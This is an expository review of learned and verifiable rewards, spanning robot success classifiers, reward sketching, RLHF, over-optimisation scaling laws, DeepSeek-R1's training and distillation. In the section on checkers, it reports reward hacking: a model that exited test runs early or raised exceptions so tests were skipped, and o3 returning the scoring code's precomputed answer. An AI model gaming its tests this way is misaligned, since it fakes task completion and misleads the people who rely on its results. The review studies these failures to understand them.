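Draping a cloth, like scrambling an egg, is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula. The result did not depend on a trained expert or a simulated labeller, but a ground-truth reward played a small part in the preparation. The researchers used three simulated tasks where the simulator can measure success to choose how often to update the classifier and whether to smooth its output. Someone with a new task could also tune on simulated tasks.

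Using the policy's images as failures causes a different problem once the policy starts to succeed. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem on simulated arms, with 100 human demonstrations per task. When the agent's behaviour looks as good as the person's, the discriminator can distinguish them only by irrelevant details, such as where other objects lie on the table. The reward then no longer depends on the task, and performance gets worse. A standard adversarial imitator could lift a block but failed when two irrelevant blocks lay nearby.

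Żołna and colleagues penalised the discriminator whenever it could tell human episodes from agent episodes by their opening frames, which contain little or no task behaviour. They also ended episodes early once the agent seemed to be succeeding, so that few of the failure images showed success. With both changes, agents matched the human operators on four tasks.

### Reward curves drawn over video

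A success label doesn't show which part of an attempt went well. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) collected more detailed judgements. An annotator moves through a video of the robot and draws a curve from 0 to 1 showing how close the task is to completion, with the top of the scale reserved for success. One person can annotate hundreds of frames per minute this way.

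Annotators mostly agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but they used the scale differently. The researchers therefore trained the reward network mainly on the order of frames. If an annotator's curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the network's reward should be at least 0.1 higher there, and any shortfall counts as loss. Suppose the curve has values of 0.6 and 0.3 at two frames, and the network predicts 0.55 and 0.50. The network's gap is 0.05, which is 0.05 short of the required 0.1, so the loss is 0.05. A second loss term pushes the reward above 0.9 for successful frames and below 0.7 for the rest.

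The network then assigned rewards to all stored recordings, including those made for other tasks, and a policy was trained on them with offline reinforcement learning. For the two block tasks, the stored robot data totaled 193 hours.

| Task | Sketched episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a green block | 894 | 80% with familiar objects, 50% with new ones |
| Stack green on red | 1,201 | 60% with familiar objects, 40% with new ones |
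| Lift a cloth | 585 | 74% |
| Insert a USB key | About 165 | Over 80% |

The USB policy learned by practising on the robot rather than from stored data. It started from 100 sketched human demonstrations, and an annotator added about 65 sketches during the eight hours of training.

The sketches for the first three tasks covered only 2% to 3% of the stored episodes but still took a lot of work. Someone sketching 200 frames per minute would need up to about 20 hours for the 1,201 stacking episodes, which last up to 200 frames each. Cabi and colleagues did not compare the result with a hand-crafted reward, so it is unclear whether writing one would have taken longer.

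Policies also exploited these reward networks. In early rounds, some undesired behaviours earned high rewards, a problem the researchers call "delusions". Annotators then sketched rewards for episodes that showed the problem, and the researchers retrained the reward network and the policy. Each task typically needed two or three such rounds. As in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, people had to keep judging new behaviour as the policy changed.

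The learned reward may have helped mainly by making old recordings useful for new tasks. Policies trained only on recordings of the task itself failed completely in five of six test conditions, even though they used the same reward network. Cabi and colleagues expect sketching to be hard for tasks where speed matters or where movements repeat, such as walking.

### Rewards from videos of people

Videos of people handling objects are plentiful, and making them doesn't require a robot. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) uses about 220,000 such short clips to learn a distance between images. In one version, a network learns, without human labels, to predict how much time passes between two frames of a clip. In the other, it learns a representation in which frames close in time lie close together. The robot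 receives a picture of the goal, and its reward is the negative distance from the current camera image to that picture.

These rewards were tested only on simulated arms, usually with the simulator's sparse success reward added. On a puck-pushing task, training on the success reward alone took about ten times as many steps to reach the same performance as training on both. But without the success reward, the arm only copied the gripper's position in the goal picture and ignored the puck. The position of a person's hand is a good guide to how far a clip has progressed, so the network can predict time fairly well without using the object's position.

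Opening a drawer had the same problem until the researchers added a second goal picture for the intermediate stage. With both pictures, the time-prediction reward did about as well on its own as the sparse reward. Closing a drawer worked without the success reward or an extra picture.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) instead learned a reward from videos of the task itself. Its network learns to match frames that show the same stage of the task in videos of different demonstrators. The reward is the negative squared distance, in the network's internal representation, between the current image and the average final frame. In the paper's main benchmark, simulated agents of four different shapes sweep three blocks into a zone. A reward learned from three of the shapes trained the fourth at least as quickly as the benchmark's own reward did.

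However, the 1,000 demonstrations per shape came from policies the researchers had trained on that same benchmark reward, and they discarded the failures, so this experiment has the same limitation as Ho and Ermon's. A second experiment used videos of real people to teach a simulated arm to push a puck, and the arm learned faster than with the simulator's sparse reward alone. Alakuijala and colleagues consider this version of the task easier than theirs because the videos resembled the robot's task and the policy received the puck's position directly. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a policy on a physical robot.

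### General reward models

The classifiers and sketches above have to be made again for each task. Recent projects instead train one vision-language model to judge many tasks from a video and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that scores a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete).

Public collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They used language models to write new instructions that the robot in an existing video had only partly carried out or had not carried out at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure when paired with the instruction to clean the pot. The researchers also cut videos short before the task was complete. Another set of recordings, RoboArena, contained natural failures with progress scores from human evaluators.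 Without the artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

The larger model had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 test examples whose scores people had verified. This was the lowest error of 22 models, just below GPT-5 mini's 0.69. To test whether the larger model was accurate enough for training, Lee and colleagues used it to provide rewards for a physical arm on two tasks, neither of which was in the model's training data. They started from a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it with DSRL, a reinforcement learning algorithm that leaves the original policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

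| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward achieved 64% of the improvement that human rewards gave on the first task and 88% on the second. It clearly improved on the starting policy, but its shortfall against human rewards is less certain because the difference is five trials on one task and two on the other.

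The human and model rewards also differed in scale as well as accuracy, because the person gave 0 or 1 while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. In earlier simulated experiments, Lee and colleagues found that a model trained to predict progress scores was nearly as useful as the true success reward, while a model trained to predict only success or failure was much worse. The finer scale may therefore have partly made up for RoboReward's errors.

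In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot. The model estimates progress at every frame and predicts when the task is complete. For a successful demonstration of T frames, the target progress at frame t is t/T. This formula doesn't work for a failed attempt, where progress can rise and then fall.

The model therefore also learns to pick the better of two recordings, using comparisons that a program can create without human raters. A successful demonstration ranks above a failed attempt, a recording of the right task above one of another task, and a video that runs forwards above one that partly rewinds. On new scenes, the rank correlation between the model's rewards and the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts was 0.31 when the model trained on progress targets alone. Adding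 comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64.

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to improve π0, a general robot policy, on a physical arm. Success rose from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task in at most 45 minutes of training, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. Robometer supplied the rewards and determined when each episode ended, so people only had to reset the scene during training.

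With the smaller RoboReward model in its place, success reached 55% on the first task and stayed at 20% on the second. That model often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. The program then ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. As with the covered coaster, a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, whether the model was trained on 80 pictures or tens of thousands of recordings. The test was somewhat unfavourable to RoboReward, which was built to score finished attempts, not to detect success while the robot is still moving.

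*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that produces both the robot's actions and a progress reward. On four physical tasks, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. Even with this automatic reward, human intervention during training improved sample efficiency by 50% and raised success to up to 100%.

### Success labels and corrections from people

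*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A fixed formula then gives a reward of −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure. The formula is the same for every task, so the reward's information about what counts as success comes from the person.

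The learned part is a value function, which estimates from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 30. The robot is then 20 steps ahead of the original estimate. If the second prediction is 90, the robot is 40 steps behind. The program marks an action as positive if this gain exceeds a threshold for the task, and as negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions with their marks, and when it runs, it receives the positive mark as an input.

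Operators can also take over partway through an attempt to prevent or repair a mistake. The program marks every correction as positive, which assumes the operators' actions are good. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large errors and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. They don't expect corrections to improve subtler qualities, such as speed.

For T-shirts and shorts, the researchers collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50%. For boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and the number assembled per hour doubled. The 1,920 box attempts would have taken 320 robot-hours if each had used the full ten minutes allowed. On varied laundry and espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

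The researchers could also use labels to change the definition of success. In one experiment, a folded shirt counted only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Someone had to state the rule and apply it to each attempt, but nobody had to write a program that recognises a collar.

π\*0.6 learned directly from people's verdicts, which are the closest thing to a ground-truth reward on a physical task with no sensor for success. Its success therefore does not show that a robot can learn without a ground-truth reward. The method removes most of the reward engineering but still needs human supervision. RoboReward and Robometer are instead designed to predict the verdict.

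Two later papers rely even more on human corrections. *BEE* (2026) calls them indispensable because free exploration is impractical on physical robots. The method predicts how consistent people's corrections are along each dimension of movement, then keeps the policy close to the corrections where they agree and gives it more freedom where they vary. It averaged 91.2% success across three physical tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two rival methods given the same amount of practice. It also needed the fewest interventions on the physical tasks. *ROVE* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot kept improving on two physical tasks over repeated rounds of attempts and interventions.

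A correction contains more information than a reward because it shows the robot what to do instead. Results with corrections are therefore weaker evidence that a reward is enough. The laundry experiments without corrections are better evidence, although the policy in them had already learned from demonstrations.

### What people still supplied

The table lists the human input for each new task, apart from judging the final trials, and any use of a simulator's true reward.

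| System | Human input for the task | Use of a simulator's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 success images, 25 to 75 answers | Tuning the classifier |
| Cabi and colleagues | Demonstrations, takeovers, about 165 to 1,201 sketched episodes | None reported |
| Alakuijala and colleagues (simulated arms) | Goal pictures | Added to the learned reward on most tasks |
| Zakka and colleagues (simulated agents) | Videos of people for the pushing task | Training the demonstrators in the main benchmark |
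| Lee and colleagues | A written instruction | Choosing the type of score |
| Liang and colleagues | A written instruction, scene resets | Probably some labels in the training data |
| Amin and colleagues | Demonstrations, a label for each attempt, corrections on some tasks, resets | None reported |

The entry for Liang and colleagues is uncertain. Their training data include recordings from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and failed attempts by automated policies. A simulator's success check is the obvious way to identify simulated failures, so it probably supplied some of the labels. Lee and colleagues trained their final reward model on recordings of physical robots. They used a simulator's true reward only in the preliminary experiments that led them to choose a five-point progress score.

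The human input also leaves out the work of choosing between policies. Cabi and colleagues trained several policies in parallel and tried the most promising ones on the robot. In an offline experiment, Liang and colleagues tried three discount factors for each type of reward and reported the best checkpoint. Both choices depended on success in physical trials. Someone new to the task would have to run and judge those trials, or replace them with a method such as RACE.

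How much work a general reward model saves depends on whether someone has to be with the robot anyway. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training lasted 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per episode, or at least 86 episodes per task. Pressing a button after each of 86 attempts takes a few minutes. If a person already has to put the toy monkey back after every attempt, RoboReward saves only those few minutes. On that task, the policy trained with RoboReward also succeeded less often than the one trained with human rewards. The saving would be much larger if the robot could reset the scene itself or if one person supervised many robots. Amin and colleagues say that resets, labels and interventions are not yet automatic in their system.

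Training on demonstrations first also reduces how much reward information a robot needs. Amin and colleagues' policy had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before it practised any of these tasks. The policies that RoboReward and Robometer improved had also learned from demonstrations, and they started with success rates of 5% to 20%. At a 5% success rate, 86 attempts would include about four successes to reinforce. A policy that never succeeds would receive the same label after every attempt and could learn nothing from those labels. Singh and colleagues' arm did learn without demonstrations, but its tasks were short, and it started the draping task with the cloth already in its gripper.

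## Language models trained on human preferences and on checkable answers

Learned rewards have been more important for language models than for robots because a good answer is often harder to specify than a completed physical task. People can agree on what a folded shirt looks like, but when someone asks a chatbot for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for a career, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and no sensor could recognise one. For questions whose answers a program can check, however, developers have returned to rewards written as rules.

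### How a reward model scores text

The policy here is the language model, and its actions are the words it writes, though developers usually treat a whole answer as one action and reward it once, at the end. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online book, that the reward model replaces the environment used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

To build a reward model, developers take an existing language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score for each answer. They then train the model on people's choices between answers to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

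The language model then writes answers to new prompts and receives

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where r is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model it started from. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from its starting point, and its average over answers is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Suppose training makes every word of a 200-word answer 10% more likely. The logarithm is then 200 × log 1.1, or about 19, so with β = 0.1 the answer loses 1.9 points.

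The penalty is used because the reward model was trained only on answers from models close to the starting one, and it may be as wrong about other answers as the robot's classifier was about the covered coaster.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked answers written by models.

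| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | Written answers |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model learned from between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled comparisons from different rankings together. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training step prevented the overfitting.

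Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only imitated the written answers. This comparison is the most informative because it isolates the later stages of training. But InstructGPT took more human effort, since it was trained on rankings as well as the written answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether 33,000 more written answers would have done as well.

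No true reward existed here, so none of the six points of entry for one applies. People wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and judged the final models. The researchers used the reward model to choose between versions of the imitation-trained model. The imitation-trained model's prediction loss on held-out examples rose after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both its score from the reward model and people's ratings of it.

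A formula could not have replaced the rankings for most of these prompts. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, which automatic metrics can score more easily. InstructGPT is therefore evidence that a learned reward can train behaviour for which nobody can write a reward by hand, and it is much stronger evidence of this than any benchmark result.

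Ouyang and colleagues' study is weaker evidence about what the reward represents. They say they aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Their detailed instructions told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Someone still had to specify the task, but in words instead of code, as with Christiano and colleagues' instructions for robots.

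The preferences carried over to other people. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. In a separate test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices made by the contractors whose data they were trained on, and 70% of those made by other contractors.

### Over-optimisation

If a policy is trained for long enough on an imperfect reward model, it learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. Measuring this requires knowing the real quality at every stage of training, which would take an enormous number of human ratings.

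Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

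They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, without any training of the language model. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a penalty for drift. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, relative to the starting model, followed these formulas:

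Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its training data (this β is unrelated to the penalty weight above). In both formulas, the first term produces the early improvement, and the second term eventually outweighs it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning score at d = e^(α/β − 1).

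If α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 16 improves the gold score by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with 147 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Past the peak, adding candidates makes the chosen answer worse because it is increasingly likely to be one whose proxy score is too high. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

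They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Penalising drift did not improve the gold score at any given distance and worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

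If people label new answers during training and developers use them to retrain the reward model k times, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, assuming the coefficients stay the same. This fits the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, where continued labelling limited reward hacking.

The gold model is a simulated labeller with the same limitation as the ones in robot experiments. Its mistakes about what people want count as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, since labels can also fail to match what people really want. A developer with a new reward model can't see the peak, because only the proxy's score is visible and it keeps rising. Finding the peak takes new human judgements or some other measure of quality.

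Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the policy can safely move as the number of comparisons grows. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and came from a different family of models. They derived, and then tested, a law in which the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

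where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model. A small K wastes information in the comparisons, and a large one risks over-optimisation, so K should grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in K of only log 10, or 2.3.

The gain from extra labels therefore diminishes quickly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The experiments covered this range, and a curve of this shape explained 99% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gains, compared with 57% for a straight line. A curve in log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

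These experiments used only best-of-n sampling and a mathematical idealisation of reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work, so four years after Gao and colleagues' paper, this measurement still used a stand-in for human preferences. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and work in which averaging several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

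### Rewards from checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how much a language model can learn from verifiable rewards. The researchers trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it any worked solutions. R1-Zero earned one reward for a correct result and another, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning between the required markers.

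For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the group's:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the accuracy reward gives no signal.

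R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The experiments with random rewards showed that part of such a gain can come from skills the model already had, but DeepSeek achieved this result without anyone writing out reasoning for the model to copy.

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because its researchers had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to fix this would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. In the terms of Gao and colleagues' experiment, a long training run moves the policy far from its starting point, and a learned reward is least reliable at that distance. Whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct does not depend on how far the policy has moved.

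DeepSeek also used learned rewards to make the final R1 model helpful and safe in conversation. The last stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, but the researchers used the preference rewards only in the final 400 because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one case they documented, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on competitive programming problems fell. This is direct evidence of over-optimisation against a reward model used in practice, measured with test results instead of a gold model, although programming skill is only one part of what people want from a chatbot.

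Reports from 2026 describe similar mixtures. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), about a model from the Chinese laboratory StepFun, gives this breakdown:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, instruction following, code | Rule-based checkers |
| Science and mathematics | A model that verifies the answer |
| Open-ended requests | A reward model that compares the answer with a fixed reference |
| Search | A language model that scores matching entities |
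| Research reports | A language model that applies a rubric |

Even for science and mathematics, StepFun replaced a standard answer-matching program with a model, which improved results by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting fewer correct answers, since a correct answer can fail to match the reference character for character.

### Checkers need engineering too

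A verifiable reward can take a lot of work to set up. DeepSeek's researchers collected 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic questions, all in forms that a program could grade. They left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. A proof checker can verify a proof written in a formal language, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly in that language.

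DeepSeek needed tests to check solutions to programming problems, but the official tests for more than 7,600 problems from two competition websites were not public. It had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. The researchers discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then kept those that exposed errors in incorrect submissions. The ground truth in this reward therefore came partly from programmers' submissions that the websites had already judged.

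Models can exploit gaps in such tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned two tricks while training on programming tasks. It ended the program before all the tests had run, with a signal that the test system treated as success. It also raised an exception that made the system skip the tests. Both tricks worked across many tasks because the tasks shared the same flawed test system.

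METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more elaborate case in 2025, when it asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster version of a piece of code. The model's program searched the running evaluation for the correct result, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned that instead of computing anything.

These failures are more like the circling boat in CoastRunners than like errors in a reward model. In both cases, the rule worked as written but left out something the designers wanted. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training language models is robust to erroneous rewards. That is plausible for random errors, but a bug that a model can learn to trigger is a systematic error, and more training makes the model better at triggering it.

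A solution can also reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe process reward models, which address this by scoring each step. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so some researchers estimate them by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the known answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the step scores 0.75. The reward is still learned, but its labels come from the ground truth, like those of a simulated labeller in Atari. Zhong and colleagues report that these estimates are worse at finding incorrect steps than a language model acting as a judge.

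*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that a developer who can check correctness may also want to reward style, consistency or length. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a hand-crafted reward to R1's training, equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced performance on programming. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the output easier to read, which checking answers doesn't measure.

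### Should rewards come from consequences?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that going beyond human knowledge requires rewards grounded in what actually happens. People and reward models usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the rating reflects what the judge expects to work. If an agent finds a better approach that the judge doesn't appreciate, it gets a low reward and learns to abandon the approach. Silver and Sutton conclude that such rewards limit the agent to what its judges can recognise.

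They still see a role for human feedback. Someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is feedback on an actual result rather than a rating of the recipe. They also suggest rewarding a health assistant based on measurements such as heart rate and sleep, and using the user's feedback to adjust which measurements count.

The theory of learning from comparisons partly supports them. Comparisons can take a policy beyond its examples, as in the corridor, but only in directions that the labeller recognises as better. Zhong and colleagues also note that people struggle to evaluate complex behaviour from systems that surpass them. R1-Zero fits the argument too, because its reward depended on the result and not on the reasoning, so the model could develop methods that a human rater might have marked down.

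The main objection is that most of what people want from a language model can't be checked automatically. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a dependable reward is difficult to build for writing. For such tasks, DeepSeek used human annotation to create training examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. Consequences can also arrive too late, or depend on too many other things, to serve as a reward. For example, a student's exam result comes months after a tutoring session and reflects much besides the tutor.

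Measured consequences also have to be turned into a reward, which brings back the problems of reward engineering. An assistant rewarded for a user's step count might encourage someone with an injured knee to keep walking. User feedback could correct this, but then the reward again depends on human judgement, although Silver and Sutton's proposal changes when people judge and how much they know by then.

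### Rubrics and model judges

Developers have tried to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checker by scoring answers on separate criteria. A rubric lists the criteria, a language model judges whether an answer meets each one, and a program combines the verdicts into a score. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and third, it scores 7 out of 10. Each verdict is easier to inspect than a single score from a reward model, but none is based on what happens when the answer is used.

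*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria per prompt. That is about 3,000 criteria, a lot of specification for a small dataset. The judging was cheap, at about $12 for 50 training steps. Of 81 held-out prompts, the number with answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, while the answers became a third shorter. The shorter answers are reassuring because longer ones are a common way to exploit a judge.

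The gain is probably somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the same 81 prompts. The average score during training also rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. Gao and colleagues use "over-optimisation" to mean that the training reward keeps rising while true quality falls, so this decline is not an example of it. Detecting over-optimisation would require a measure of quality independent of the rubric.

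DeepSeek's model-judged reward for R1, from 2025, shows why benchmarks should be independent of the reward used in training. During the final stage of training, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges open-ended answers. Its scores on mathematics and programming rose only slightly. But DeepSeek had trained the helpfulness reward on 66,000 comparisons made by another of its language models, using ArenaHard's prompt format. The reward and the benchmark therefore relied on similar judgments, and part of the improvement may come from R1 learning what such judges prefer. R1 also tied for first place in the style-adjusted ranking of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. This is better evidence that people liked the answers, although it doesn't show how much the preference reward contributed.

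Experts don't have to write every rubric. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model learned to write criteria from 19,000 examples produced by a larger one. Other language models then used these criteria to revise their writing. Compared with revisions based on human-curated criteria, the results scored the same for one writer model (0.803) and higher for two others (0.846 against 0.824, and 0.864 against 0.838). This suggests that models can do much of the drafting of criteria, as they have with reward code for robots. It is only indirect evidence about training, because a criterion that helps a model revise a draft may still be easy to exploit over thousands of training steps.

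The supervision has often only moved to an earlier stage. For *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model wrote three to five weighted criteria per prompt after seeing seven answers ordered from best to worst, so the criteria depended on an existing judgment of which answers were better. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how to train the judge. Several of the strongest available models apply the rubric to each answer, and the judge is rewarded for matching their median verdict. The median removes errors that only one model makes, but if most of the models overrate confident writing, the judge is rewarded for overrating it too.

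Some developers combine judges with checkers to limit such errors. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by five to give a reward of up to 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and gives either 0 or 25. The developers combine the judge's rewards and the program's in a ratio of nine to one, and report that the checked rewards reduce reward hacking. If so, a small amount of ground truth can help even when most of the reward comes from a model's judgement. But a program must be able to check part of the task, which is rarely possible for essays or career advice.

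## Language models that learn from models trained on checked answers

Through distillation, a verifiable reward can influence a model that never receives it. A developer trains a teacher model on checked answers, collects its worked solutions, and trains a student model to reproduce them. The student learns by plain behavioural cloning, with the next word of each solution as the action to copy. The teacher has the same role as the trained expert in Ho and Ermon's experiments on simulated robots.

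### Where the checker enters

In 2025, DeepSeek released R1 alongside six distilled models built on existing Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the steps that *DeepSeek-R1* describes depend on known answers or test suites.

| Step | Use of the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning | Reward for correct results |
| Collect a few thousand of its solutions as a starting point for R1 | Removal of incorrect solutions |
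| Train an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning | Reward for correct results |
| Collect about 600,000 solutions from that version | Removal of incorrect solutions |
| Train the small models on the solutions | None |
| Test the small models | Scores on questions with known answers |

For some questions that its rules could not grade, DeepSeek gave an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, the known answer and had it judge whether the solution was correct. The final collection has 804,745 samples, three quarters of them mathematics or code. About 178,000 are general requests such as creative writing and role-play, for which DeepSeek partly reused V3's training data. People mainly influenced the style of the reasoning. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational tone, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results.

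### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B directly on verifiable rewards, for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
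| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The student did better on every test without receiving any rewards. But its teacher was about 20 times larger, and size seems to matter for discovering good reasoning. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. These models made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Distillation gave the student strategies that it might not have found by trial and error.

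The advantage isn't always this large. *Scale or Reason* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result, in which distillation averaged 71.55 and reinforcement learning alone 58.45, with a similar experiment by the French company Mistral. Mistral's distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71, and the one trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.91. A better recipe for direct training might therefore close much of the gap. Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek didn't apply reinforcement learning to its distilled models but expected that it would improve them substantially, and the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends distilling first and then optionally adding reinforcement learning.

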